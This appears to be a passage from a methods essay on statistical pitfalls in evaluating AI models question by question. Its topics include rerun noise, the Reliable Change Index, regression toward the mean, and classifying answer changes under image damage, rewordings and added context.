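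The same counts give the noise floor. If a question was answered correctly in one or three of the four runs, half of all pairs of runs differ on it. If it was answered correctly in two, two thirds of the pairs differ. On average, two runs therefore differ on about 65 questions, or 32%. Zhang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.1 once with the simulator's output placed directly in its context. Compared with the first outline run, 42 questions were right only with the direct output and 23 only with the outline, again a total of 65. The imbalance suggests that direct output helps on average. But because the total is no higher than between two identical runs, an evaluator can't tell which of the 42 questions benefited.

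The flips were spread unevenly over the benchmark. Results were mixed on 47% of questions with up to 10,000 characters of simulator output, and on 74% of those with 20,000 to 50,000. The 200 questions come from only 21 simulation scenarios, so they provide less evidence than 200 unrelated questions would.

### What repeated failures rule out

A limit on the success probability of a single question needs no assumption about the other questions. If the success probability is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest success probability that is still compatible with the failures at the 95% level:

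**upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)**

| Runs per condition | Upper limit after failures only | Change between two conditions needed to exceed chance, near *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 26% | 0.44 |
| 20 | 14% | 0.31 |
| 50 | 6% | 0.20 |
| 100 | 3% | 0.14 |

A model that fails a question four times in a row could still be more likely than not to get it right on any given run. Similarly, four right answers out of four show only that the success probability is at least 47%. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random fails four times in a row 32% of the time, and it takes 11 straight failures to show that a model does worse than guessing.

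The third column comes from the usual formula for the difference between two shares, 1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This approximation is rough for four runs. The required change is largest when *p* is near 0.5 and shrinks as *p* approaches 0 or 1.

### The Reliable Change Index

Clinical psychologists face a similar problem when deciding whether a patient has improved or merely scored differently on a questionnaire. Their standard tool is the Reliable Change Index, which Jacobson and Truax helped to establish. *Assessing individual-level change in dementia research* explains that a change counts as reliable only if it exceeds what measurement error alone would be expected to produce, so a less consistent questionnaire requires a larger change. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) applied the index to language models, with benchmark questions in place of patients.

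The study compares versions of a model, not versions of an input. Cacioli put 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro to two pairs of small models, Llama 3 and 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 and 3, with ten samples per question and model at a temperature of 0.7. The calculation has five steps:

1. For each question and model, compute the share of the ten answers that are right.
2. Estimate reliability, the consistency of these scores. Split each question's ten answers at random into two halves of five, and correlate the two sets of scores across all questions. Because five answers are less reliable than ten, convert the correlation *r* with the Spearman-Brown formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*). Repeat with 1,000 random splits and take the median.
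3. Calculate each model's standard error of measurement, which is the standard deviation of its question scores × √(1 − reliability).
4. Combine the two models' errors into the standard error of the difference, √(error₁² + error₂²).
5. Divide each question's change in score by this standard error. Above 1.96, the question has reliably improved. Below −1.96, it has reliably deteriorated. Anything between counts as no reliable change.

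The value 1.96 comes from assuming that the index is normally distributed when nothing has changed, as *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index* notes for the clinical version. Under that assumption, 5% of unchanged cases would fall outside the two limits.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Reliability, old and new version | 0.973 and 0.966 | 0.988 and 0.996 |
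| Standard error of the difference | 0.085 | 0.055 |
| Smallest reliable change | 0.167 | 0.107 |
| Questions reliably improved | 321 | 306 |
| Questions reliably deteriorated | 270 | 254 |

Each score is based on ten answers and moves in steps of 0.1, so both thresholds require a change of at least two answers. Before classifying, Cacioli excluded the questions that both versions always got right or both always got wrong, which left 952 for Llama and 652 for Qwen. The study's Llama totals conflict, since the counts in the table add up to 591 changed questions, but the overall rate of change (21.3% of 2,000 questions) and the comparison with greedy runs imply about 426.

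The strongest argument for sampling each question several times comes from comparing repeated samples with single runs. Cacioli also ran the Llama pair once at temperature zero. Of the 425 questions that had changed reliably, 179 (42%) showed no change in the single runs. A question that falls from ten right answers to six can easily remain right at temperature zero. The single runs also flagged 329 questions as changed, of which 83 (25%) had not changed reliably. This 25% is a share of flagged questions, though Cacioli describes it as a share of unchanged ones. About 5% of all questions without a reliable change were flagged.

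### Testing the threshold

A change of two answers in ten is too small to be reliable for many questions. If a question has a success probability of 0.5 under both versions, each score has a binomial standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/10), or 0.158. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of 0.224, which gives a 95% margin of 1.96 × 0.224, or 0.44. The Llama threshold of 0.167 is well below that margin.

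| Success probability under both versions | Threshold from binomial error | Share of unchanged questions that the Llama threshold calls reliably changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 50% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.26 | 24% |
| 0.02 or 0.98 | 0.12 | 3% |

The Llama threshold is so low because it reflects the average error across the benchmark, and most questions have little error. In ten samples, Llama 3 got 906 of the 2,000 questions wrong every time and 524 right every time. The same threshold applies to these questions and to the 570 with mixed results. Cacioli acknowledges the problem, but reports finding even more reliable change with separate thresholds for each difficulty level, and concludes that the single threshold is conservative. The binomial calculation contradicts that conclusion for questions of middling difficulty. Separate thresholds may have led to more reliable change because scores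 within a narrow band of difficulty have a small standard deviation. If the reliability figure stays the same, step 3 then produces a smaller error and a lower threshold.

Many of the changes are nevertheless too large to be noise. Among the 426 Llama questions, the median change was 0.50, so at least 213 questions moved by five answers or more. By chance, at most about 40 of the 952 analysed questions would move that much. For Qwen, the median change was 0.90. The main conclusion, that small net gains in accuracy hid large movements in both directions, therefore holds under a stricter threshold.

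Cacioli also compared the counts with a permutation null, which shows what to expect if the version labels carried no information. To build it, Cacioli shuffled the labels 1,000 times, keeping each block of ten answers together. In 95% of shuffles, at most 229 Llama questions and 299 Qwen questions changed in a given direction. Qwen's 306 improvements exceed the limit of 299, but its 254 deteriorations do not.

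The limits suggest that this null tests only the balance between gains and losses. Swapping a question's two labels turns a gain into an equal loss, so the total number of changes stays the same. If 560 changes fell randomly into gains and losses, the 95% limit in each direction would be about 299, which matches the published limit for Qwen. The Qwen result therefore shows only that deteriorations were not unusually numerous compared with improvements, not that they were noise. For Llama, 426 changes would give a limit of about 230, close to the published 229. Gains and losses can't both exceed half of a fixed total, so the finding that Llama's 321 and 270 both beat the null probably results from the conflicting counts.

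A better null for this purpose would shuffle individual answers. For each question, the evaluator pools the 20 answers, splits them at random into two groups of ten and applies the threshold to each group. Any change between the groups is then due to chance.

The method can be applied to input conditions by treating the clean input as the old version and the altered input as the new one. Each altered input has to stay the same across its reruns, because drawing new random noise for every run would mix differences between the draws with the model's own variation. A threshold based on each question's own binomial error is also safer than the single threshold. Testing more conditions produces more false alarms. With ten conditions and a 5% error rate for each, up to 40% of unaffected questions could show at least one "reliable" change.

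### Regression toward the mean

Selecting questions by a noisy first result makes later results look different even if the inputs stay the same. Some of the answers a model got right on the first run were lucky, so its accuracy on those questions tends to fall on later runs. Likewise, its accuracy tends to rise on the questions it first got wrong. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean.

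Across GPT-5.1's four runs, an average of 32% of the answers that were right in one run were wrong in another, and the same share of wrong answers became right. An evaluator who had blurred the images between those runs might have reported loss and correction rates of 32%, even if the blur had no effect.

Cacioli's data show the same pattern. Of 454 questions that Llama 3 got right at most twice in ten, 163 reliably improved with Llama 3.1 and none deteriorated. Of 187 that it got right at least eight times in ten, 105 deteriorated and none improved. Cacioli attributes this partly to regression to the mean and partly to the limits of the scale, since a score near zero has little room to fall. The exclusion rule adds to the effect, because a question that Llama 3 always got wrong stayed in the analysis only if Llama 3.1 got it right at least once.

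Regression is a weaker explanation for differences between subjects. Llama 3.1 had more deteriorations than improvements in physics but not in law, and Qwen 3 had the reverse. Cacioli takes this as a sign that training had real effects, because regression alone would not produce this imbalance in a different subject for each model family.

The remedy is to select questions with one set of runs and measure the change with another. An evaluator might use ten clean runs to find the questions that the model usually gets right, then discard those results and compare ten new clean runs with ten blurred ones. The new clean scores will be lower than the first ones, and only the gap between the new clean scores and the blurred scores can be due to blur.

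### How many reruns to use

The number of runs needed depends on the claim. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an agent benchmark with typical variation needs about 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point change in average accuracy, and 36 to detect a 1-point change. These figures apply to the average over 500 tasks, not to any single task.

Five runs of a question per condition are enough for a first estimate of the noise floor. Ten runs are enough to detect a collapse from nearly always right to nearly always wrong, but not a fall in success probability from 0.6 to 0.4. Twenty runs are a sensible minimum for labelling a question "always wrong", although a question that fails all twenty could still have a success probability as high as 14%. Lowering that upper limit to below 5% takes 59 failures in a row.

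Testing 200 questions under six conditions with 20 runs each requires 24,000 answers. Adaptive methods reduce this number by adding runs only where uncertainty remains. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends continuing until the credible intervals, the ranges likely to contain the true values, narrow to a preset width. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes a method that chooses which prompt to run next, which needed fewer samples than running all prompts equally often.

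The rule for when to stop running trials has to match the evaluation's purpose. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that cut 57% to 97% of the trials from evaluations with about 200 questions and ten runs per question, while changing the average score very little. With the largest cut, it stopped after 54 of 2,000 trials, so at least 146 of the 200 questions were never run. That is fine for estimating an average but useless for sorting questions. The software also samples more cautiously when measured performance is below 1%, because stopping early could miss a rare success, and an evaluator looking for impossible questions needs to do the same.

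A hierarchical model makes better use of data from few runs. It treats the questions' success probabilities as draws from a shared distribution, estimates that distribution from all the data, and uses it to correct each question's score. The correction matters because scores from a few runs are more spread out than the true probabilities. In GPT-5.1's four runs, the standard deviation of the question scores is 0.36. Subtracting the variance due to reruns, as Wang recommends when there are few runs per question, lowers the standard deviation to about 0.30.

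If all success probabilities are considered equally likely before the runs, the corrected estimate for a question with *k* right answers in *n* runs is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Four failures in four runs give 0.17 instead of 0, and four successes give 0.83 instead of 1. To study input changes, the statistical model also needs a term for each condition's average effect and another for how far each question departs from that average. For a benchmark like PHREEQC-MCQ-200, it should also include the scenarios. The evaluator can then report, for example, a 90% probability that blur lowered a question's success probability by at least 0.3, instead of assigning every question to a class.

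The shared distribution is an assumption, and it matters most for questions that were never answered correctly in any run. If the distribution doesn't allow for a group of impossible questions, the statistical model will estimate success rates above zero for these questions, however hard they are. Comparing the results with those from a second version that allows such a group shows how much the conclusion depends on that choice. Where the two versions disagree about a question, rerunning it more times is the best way to settle it.

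## Sorting questions when the damage increases step by step

On a severity ladder, a question's path is its result on the clean input followed by its results from the mildest damage to the strongest. Sui and colleagues sort these paths into six classes, which separate answers that disappear permanently from answers that come back.

### The six classes

In the example paths, R stands for a right answer and W for a wrong one.

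| Class | Clean | Levels 1 to 5 | Number of possible paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | R | R R R R R | 1 |
| Transient loss | R | R W W R R | 26 |
| Persistent loss | R | R R W W W | 5 |
| Always wrong | W | W W W W W | 1 |
| Transient correction | W | W R W W W | 26 |
| Persistent correction | W | W W W R R | 5 |

Each question is sorted by whether its result ever differs from the clean one and, if so, whether it later returns. If the result is the same at every level, the question is always correct or always wrong. Otherwise, the change is transient if the result at any level after the first change matches the clean one, and persistent if none does. For example, a question that is right (R) on the clean input and then goes R W R R W as damage increases, where W is wrong, is a transient loss even though it ends wrong, because the model answered correctly again at the third and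 fourth levels.

The transient classes cover 26 of the 32 possible paths after each clean result. A question answered wrongly only at level 2 therefore gets the same label as one whose answer alternates between right and wrong at every level, so storing the full path alongside the label is worthwhile.

These labels are meaningful only when the damage levels are nested, meaning that each level keeps all the damage from the levels below it. In the text levels of *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026), for example, each replacement word stays in place at every higher level.

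### How BENCH-C works

Sui and colleagues applied the six classes to BENCH-C, a set of questions they chose because damage to the image changes the answers. They began with 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six existing benchmarks and 19 kinds of damage, including blur, noise and weather effects, at five levels each. Three small models answered the damaged versions. For each question and kind of damage, Sui and colleagues measured how much a model's answer varied across the five levels. If a question has *K* options and the model chose option *k* at a share π*ₖ* of the levels, the variation is:

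**K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of the squared shares π*ₖ*²)**

With four options, the answers A, A, A, B, B give 4/3 × (1 − 0.36 − 0.16), or 0.64. Five identical answers give zero, whether they are right or wrong.

All three models showed some variation on 1,750 questions. Sui and colleagues gave each of these questions a second score for how much its image and wording differed from those of questions already picked. They added the two scores and kept the 849 questions with an above-average total. Web pages, maps and charts are more common among these 849 than among the original 4,000.

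Thirteen other vision-language models, which take both images and text, then answered the clean questions and 80,655 damaged versions (849 × 19 × 5). Each combination of model, question and kind of damage is one path, for a total of 209,703.

### Measuring the support for an answer

A model can keep the right answer while becoming much less sure of it. To detect this, Sui and colleagues recorded the probability each model gave to every option and calculated three quantities.

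The *entropy shift* (ΔS) measures whether the probabilities became more evenly spread across the options. It is the normalised entropy on the damaged image minus the normalised entropy on the clean one. Normalised entropy is 0 if one option has all the probability and 1 if all options have the same probability.

The *alignment shift* (ΔC) measures the change in the mismatch between the model's confidence and its results. The mismatch is 1 minus the probability of the chosen option if the answer is right, and that probability itself if the answer is wrong. A positive shift means the mismatch grew.

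The *Robustness Alignment Score* (RAS) combines the two, where [*x*]₊ means *x* if it is positive and zero otherwise:

**RAS = −ΔC − [ΔC]₊ × [−ΔS]₊ − [ΔS]₊ × [−ΔC]₊**

A worse fit lowers the score, and lowers it further if the probabilities also became more concentrated, as they do when a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. A better fit raises the score, but the last term makes this increase smaller if the probabilities became more evenly spread.

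Suppose a model gives the right option, A, the highest probability both before and after the damage:

| | Clean image | Damaged image |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Misfit between confidence and result | 0.15 | 0.60 |

Here ΔS is +0.50 and ΔC is +0.45. Neither extra penalty applies, so RAS is −0.45. This question would count as kept in a four-cell table.

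When a company does not reveal its model's option probabilities, Sui and colleagues estimate them by asking the same question many times. In a check on 100 questions with one model, the average RAS was −0.036 with estimated probabilities and −0.037 with the actual ones.

### What BENCH-C found

The table gives averages over all models, kinds of damage and levels.

| Clean result to damaged result | Share of pairs | ΔS | ΔC | RAS |
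|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 39.91% | +0.029 | +0.019 | −0.019 |
| Right to wrong | 12.04% | +0.106 | +0.679 | −0.709 |
| Wrong to right | 4.82% | +0.012 | −0.516 | +0.462 |
| Wrong to wrong | 43.23% | +0.012 | −0.006 | −0.021 |

Sui and colleagues correctly conclude that preserved answers can lose support, but the average loss is small. For an answer that stays right, ΔC equals the fall in the probability of the right option, which averages 1.9 percentage points. The finding matters mostly for individual questions with much larger falls, like the one in the example.

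Answers that switched between right and wrong also account for most of the overall RAS, contributing −0.063 of the −0.080 average when each row is weighted by its share. RAS therefore mostly follows accuracy loss when models are compared. Qwen2.5-VL lost the most accuracy (11.5 points) and had the worst RAS (−0.118), although it still answered more damaged questions correctly than any other model.

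RAS can also give a good score when damage turns a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the probabilities on the clean image are 0.26 for the right option, A, and 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 for B, C and D. Damage then swaps the probabilities of A and B, so the model answers B. The misfit drops from 0.74 to 0.26 and RAS is +0.48, although the probabilities barely changed. This can happen whenever the top probability is below one half.

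Such near ties do not seem typical of BENCH-C. When an answer goes from right to wrong, ΔC equals the top probability on the clean image plus the top probability on the damaged image, minus 1. The average ΔC of 0.679 therefore means that the models gave their chosen option a probability of about 0.84, averaged over the clean and damaged images. For answers that went from wrong to right, the corresponding average is 0.76. These averages could still include many near ties, and the probabilities cover only the answer options and may overstate a model's confidence.

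Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, give some indirect evidence on whether a fall in support at one level predicts a wrong answer at the next. They averaged the probabilities that models gave to their own answers as image resolution fell. After they removed the part of the pattern common to all models, a model's answer probabilities still followed its own loss of accuracy, but only weakly (a correlation of 0.23). The result also concerns groups of questions, so it does not show that RAS can warn of failure on a particular question.

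Across the damage levels, Sui and colleagues found that persistent losses had worse RAS values than transient losses, and that persistent corrections had more support than transient ones. Some of this may be due to arithmetic, because a persistent loss can include five wrong levels and a transient loss at most four. The published figures give the average RAS for each class as a number, but show the share of paths in each class only by the size of bars and markers.

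### What guessing alone produces

A model that ignores the image can still produce all six classes. Suppose it guesses among four options independently at each level, with a 0.25 chance of being right each time. If it got a question wrong on the clean image, the probability that it stays wrong at all five levels is 0.75⁵, or 23.7%. A persistent correction requires wrong guesses up to some level and right guesses at every level after it. The five such paths have a combined probability of 11.8%, which leaves 64.5% for transient corrections.

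The table extends the calculation to two other success probabilities. In every row, damage has no effect on the model.

| Success probability at every level | Always correct | Transient loss | Persistent loss | Always wrong | Transient correction | Persistent correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1% | 64.5% | 35.4% | 23.7% | 64.5% | 11.8% |
| 0.50 | 3.1% | 81.3% | 15.6% | 3.1% | 81.3% | 15.6% |
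| 0.90 | 59.0% | 33.6% | 7.4% | 0.0% | 33.6% | 66.4% |

The three columns for correct and lost answers are shares of the questions answered correctly on the clean image. The other three are shares of those answered incorrectly.

The bottom row shows how much a question's category depends on the clean result. If a model usually gets a question right but happens to miss it on the clean image, the question is classed as a persistent correction 66.4% of the time. This is regression toward the mean again, and asking the clean question several times reduces it. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) asked each unaltered question three times and used the average as the baseline.

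These shares also depend on the length of the ladder. With four answer options, a model that guesses will be "always wrong" on an average of 42.2% of questions on a ladder with three levels of damage, but only 1.3% on one with 15. An evaluator can't compare class shares from ladders of different lengths without calculating the guessing baseline for each.

Near the top of many ladders, models do about as well as they would by guessing. Kim and Moon found that strong blur or blocked image areas lowered the accuracy of open models on multiple-choice questions only to the guessing level. Accuracy at that level does not mean the model makes a fresh guess each time. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) replaced 346 pictures of skin lesions with black images, and MedGemma, a model for medical images, chose option A all 346 times. Once a model gives the same answer every time,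 it produces no transient changes.

Models in BENCH-C do not guess independently at each level either. Their initially wrong answers became right at 10.03% of the damaged levels, an average of about 0.5 levels per path of five. At most about half of these paths can therefore include a right answer, so at least about half are always wrong, compared with 23.7% under independent guessing. The models clearly tend to repeat their wrong answers, but this could be because they misread the image, lack a skill or fall back on a default answer.

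Another way to test the classes is to ask whether the order of the levels matters. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on the clean image and at three of the five damaged levels. Three right and two wrong answers can be arranged in ten ways, and only R R R W W counts as a persistent loss. If order made no difference, an average of 5 out of 50 such questions would be persistent losses. Finding 30 would be strong evidence that failures are concentrated at the most damaged levels. With one or four right answers, the chance of a persistent loss is one in five. If all five answers are wrong, the test can't show whether order matters, because every order gives the same path.

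It also helps to leave out groups of questions on which the model does no better than guessing with clean images, because sorting them would only describe its guesses. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies this rule and leaves out the questions about distance for one model.

### The edge problem

The label "persistent" is problematic at level 5, the highest damage level. A question the model first fails there counts as a persistent loss because there is no later level at which the model could recover. If the model had instead first failed at level 4 and then answered correctly at level 5, the question would have counted as a transient loss.

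This affects many of the labels that arise by chance. If a model has a 0.90 probability of answering correctly at every level, 7.4% of the questions it initially gets right become persistent losses, and 89% of those losses consist of a single wrong answer at the last level. If the model guesses among four options, two thirds of persistent corrections consist of a single correct guess at that level.

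Hao and Floresca's results show how much one level can matter. They used 15 levels of damage, from the clean image to an entirely black one, and started with yes-or-no questions about medical scans that MedGemma had answered correctly and with high confidence. On 42 of 128 questions, the model failed as noise increased but recovered the right answer at a higher level. When Hao and Floresca left out the black image, only 2 recoveries remained. For blur, the number of recoveries fell from 47 to 20.

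A black image is a useful control, but it should not count as a step in the damage series because it contains no information about the scan. A right answer at that step means only that the model's default answer happens to match the reference. With the skin-lesion pictures, all 64 apparent recoveries were on questions whose reference answer was A, the option the model chose every time.

The simplest remedy is to give changes that first appear at the last level their own label, such as "changed at the end". Another is to run a sixth level only to confirm what happened at level 5, without counting changes that begin at level 6. Counting those changes would only move the problem up one level.

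### Stricter rules

An evaluator can also require more evidence before recording a change. Under one rule, a change is recorded only if the new result appears at two consecutive levels of damage. Another rule uses ten runs per level and counts the level as right if at least eight answers are right, wrong if at most two are right, and undecided otherwise.

The table shows how often each rule reports a change somewhere on a five-level ladder when the damage has no effect.

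| Rule | Reported loss, success probability 0.90 | Reported correction, success probability 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| One changed answer | 41.0% | 76.3% |
| Two consecutive changed answers | 3.7% | 20.0% |
| Ten runs per level | less than 0.01% | 0.2% |

Counting a change only if it appears at two consecutive levels removes most false losses and needs no additional runs. The rule is less effective against lucky corrections, and it misses real failures that affect only one level. Neighbouring levels also use similar images, so a model with a default answer may repeat the same lucky answer at both.

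Ten runs per level give much better protection but take ten times as much computation. They also create a new group of undecided questions. A guesser with a 0.25 chance of success gets three to seven answers right out of ten nearly half the time, so many of its levels have no clear result. Recording these levels as undecided is more informative than forcing each one to be right or wrong.

At temperature zero, repeated runs usually give the same output, so the evaluator can instead draw several random versions of the noise at each level. The labels then describe how the model responds to that amount of noise in general rather than to one particular noisy image.

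#### A failure threshold for each question

A third approach replaces the classes with a number: the severity at which the model stops answering the question reliably. The usual way to estimate it is to fit an S-shaped curve to the results:

**success probability at severity *s* = *g* + (*c* − *g*) / (1 + e^((*s* − *t*)/*w*))**

Here *c* is the success probability with little or no damage, *g* is the guessing rate, *t* is the threshold, and *w* controls how gradual the decline is. At the threshold, success is halfway between *c* and *g*. With *c* = 0.95, *g* = 0.25, *t* = 3 and *w* = 0.5, the success probabilities at levels 1 to 5 are 0.94, 0.87, 0.60, 0.33 and 0.26.

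Five single answers are too few to estimate four unknowns. The evaluator needs reruns, or a statistical model that shares information between questions. The curve also assumes that success only declines, so it can't represent a real recovery. If the model answers a question correctly 10, 2, 9, 2 and 1 times out of ten at successive levels, a smooth curve would hide the rise from 2 to 9, which deserves attention. The threshold loses its meaning if a nominally stronger level is easier for the model, as with glass blur in some earlier tests.

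A simpler threshold is the first level at which the model fails. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) uses this rule to find images a model can no longer recognise, and assigns no threshold to images the model still recognises at the strongest level. This is reasonable for collecting examples of failure, but would bias an estimate of how much damage a model tolerates.

Suppose a model first fails 20 of 100 questions at level 3, 20 more at level 4 and 20 more at level 5, and never fails the other 40. The average threshold among the failures is 4. But the model has failed only 40 questions by level 4 and 60 by level 5, so the median question first fails at level 5. The average is too low because it leaves out the 40 questions the model never fails.

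Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends before every patient has had the event of interest. They treat the remaining patients as *censored*, meaning that the event, if it happens, comes after the last observation. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) treats agents that have not ended a task after 20 steps the same way. It estimates the share of agents still running at each step and the chance that an agent stops at the next one.

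In the example, questions still right have a 20% chance of failing at level 3 (20 of 100), 25% at level 4 (20 of 80) and 33% at level 5 (20 of 60). The risk rises even though the number of new failures stays at 20. The method treats the first failure as final, so it ignores recoveries. Like the first-failure rule, it also counts failures that happen by chance. A question with a constant success probability of 0.90 has a 41% chance of failing at least once by level 5 and a 79% chance by level 15.

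#### Thresholds for a whole model

Some published thresholds describe a model as a whole rather than individual questions. Golsefid defines a Collapse Point as the first level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on unaltered questions. In tests with school maths problems, GPT-4o-mini reached this point at level 1 when the problems included irrelevant sentences and at level 3 when they included extra background material. Neither result shows which problems the model got wrong, or whether it got the same ones wrong at every later level.

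Golsefid assigned levels by how much the text had actually changed. A version intended as level 3 counted as level 2 if the software made only a level 2 change. This makes the average curve more accurate, but it can leave a problem with two versions at one level and none at another, so that problem has no complete path to sort.

You can learn little about individual questions from the shape of an average curve. *MedQ-Deg* (2026), a test of models on medical images, found that many models tolerated mild damage but lost accuracy sharply at the next level, which it calls a "cliff effect". This would happen if many questions have thresholds between those two levels, or if the step between them was large. Average accuracy can also decline gradually even if the model fails every question abruptly, as long as the thresholds are spread across the damage levels.

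### When damage seems to help

Accuracy sometimes rises when images get worse. Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this the visual-quality paradox in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They tested models on images damaged by noise, two kinds of blur, snow and fog. On MathVista, a set of maths questions with images, the older model LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 23.3% with clean images and between 24.1% and 24.8% with damaged ones, an average gain of 1.08 points.

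The effect did not hold across tasks or models. When the same model had to read text in images, its score fell under all five kinds of damage. Qwen-2.5-VL-3B, which scored 61.6% on the clean MathVista questions, did not improve under any of the five.

Chance could explain a gain of 1.08 points. MathVista's usual test subset has 1,000 questions, so the gain would be about 11 questions. If 100 answers switch between right and wrong at random, the difference between gains and losses has a standard deviation of √100, or 10 questions. The five kinds of damage are also not five independent confirmations, because Xing and colleagues compared them all with the same clean score. If that score was low by chance, all five comparisons would show a gain.

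LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B's gains on MathVista are harder to dismiss. Its score rose by 4.2 points under fog and 3.3 under noise, although both kinds of blur lowered it. These are the largest gains among many comparisons, so they need a repeat test before anyone tries to explain them. The published results include neither reruns nor counts of the questions gained and lost.

The MathVista results under fog for Phi-3-Vision and Phi-3.5-Vision also need checking. All 13 scores are identical to the clean scores, while the other kinds of damage changed most of them. Perhaps the models received clean images by mistake, or someone copied the wrong row.

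Xing and colleagues suggest that damage can help a model concentrate on the relevant part of an image. In LLaVA-v1.5-7B, measured attention to image regions became more concentrated as damage increased, but attention can also concentrate on the wrong region. The explanation would be more convincing if attention moved towards the relevant region on questions the model gained but not on questions it lost.

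#### Why corrections increase with severity

In BENCH-C, initially wrong answers improved more as damage increased, while initially right answers got worse. Sui and colleagues interpret the improvement as instability rather than reliable correction. The results of Saxena and colleagues show the same pattern. On MMBench, the share of all questions that went from wrong to right rose from 1.05% at the low level of damage to 1.78% at the high level, or from about 9% to 15% of the questions that were wrong on clean images.

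Some of this follows from how the questions were divided. Questions that start out wrong can only improve, so as the image becomes less useful and the model guesses more, its success rate on them rises from zero towards the guessing rate. Its success rate on questions that started out right falls for the same reason. We should therefore expect more corrections at high severity even if damage never helps.

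Saxena and colleagues also found one model that gained more questions than it lost. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B lost an average of 2.4% of the questions and gained about 2.8%, and its accuracy was higher than the clean score under 74% of the 133 alterations. They take this as strong evidence that the model hardly used the images. But the average net gain is only about 2 questions out of 532, and all 133 comparisons use the same clean run. If about 20 questions are so close to tied that a tiny image change decides them, the clean score could easily be 2 questions too low by chance. Running the model on several almost identical copies of each clean image would show whether it was.

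#### Comparing corrections with reshuffled answers

An evaluator can test whether the corrections are better than random changes by shuffling the model's new answers among questions and counting how many match the reference. Shuffling them among all the questions that were wrong on the clean image overstates how many would match by chance. Most of the new answers are the old wrong ones, which can't match their own question's reference but can match another's.

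A fairer test uses only the questions where the model changed its answer:

1. For each question, rule out the option that the model chose on the clean image, since that option is wrong.
2. Draw a replacement at random from the remaining options, weighted by how often the model chooses each option at that level of damage.
3. Count the replacements that match the reference answer, and repeat the draw 1,000 times.
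4. Check whether the model's actual number of corrections exceeds 95% of the random totals.

The weighting accounts for default answers. If a model chooses A for every damaged image, every replacement is also A, so the random totals equal the actual number of corrections and the test detects no difference.

The published averages for BENCH-C allow a rough version of this comparison. About 23.8% of answers changed under damage. Of all answers, 12.0% went from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right, so the remaining 6.9% went from one wrong option to another. Wrong answers that changed therefore became right about 41% of the time (4.8 out of 11.7), compared with 33% for a random choice among the three remaining options of a four-option question. The comparison is approximate because on a question with two options, any change to a wrong answer corrects it.

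Corrections can clearly exceed chance even when damage does not help. If the model has partial knowledge and the right option is often its second choice, any disturbance that dislodges the first choice will produce more right answers than a random draw would. To show a benefit from blur, the evaluator has to retest the apparent corrections with fresh clean and blurred runs, as with any questions selected by a noisy first result. Including runs with an unrelated alteration, such as a small shift in brightness, would show whether the improvement comes from blur or from any small change to the image.

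## Sorting questions across rewordings and irrelevant context

The six classes don't work for rewordings or for irrelevant text added before a question. These conditions have no natural order, so a question's class would depend on how the evaluator numbered them. The evaluator can still record whether the model was right under all, some or none of the conditions, and measure how much its answers varied.

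### Measures that do not depend on order

The table shows three invented questions with four options each, where B is always the right answer. The model answers each question once in its original wording and once in each of ten rewordings.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to the original wording | B | B | A |
| Answers to the ten rewordings | 7 B, 2 C, 1 D | 9 B, 1 C | 4 A, 3 C, 3 D |
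| Right in all, some or none | Some | Some | None |
| Average success | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Share of the most common answer | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Disagreement | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Entropy of the answers | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| Largest drop | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Disagreement is the chance that two randomly drawn answers differ. It equals 1 minus the sum of the squared answer shares, which is the BENCH-C formula without the scaling factor. Entropy is −Σ share × ln(share), divided by ln 4 to normalise it as before. The largest drop is the success rate on the original wording minus the lowest success rate on any rewording.

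Question 3 is perfectly stable if answers are scored only as right or wrong, because the model always gets it wrong, but it is the least stable of the three by entropy. Question 2 looks stable on average, but its largest drop is the maximum possible.

The largest drop in success rate across rewordings is useful only with reruns, because with one answer per wording it can only be 0 or 1 for a question the model first got right. Suppose reruns show a success rate of 0.95 on the original wording and on nine rewordings, but 0.05 on the tenth. The average drop is 0.09 and the largest is 0.90. A company whose customers word their questions in many ways may care most about the average, while someone looking for wordings that make the model fail needs the largest drop.

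"Right in all", "right in at least one" and the largest drop change with the number of rewordings, like any label that requires a result in every condition or in at least one. A model with a success probability of 0.9 on every wording gets all of them right 35% of the time with ten rewordings and 12% with 20. Even with 20 runs per wording, the lowest of its ten measured success rates would average about 0.79, an apparent drop of 0.11 although the wording has no effect. Average success does not systematically rise or fall as rewordings are added.

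### Irrelevant context

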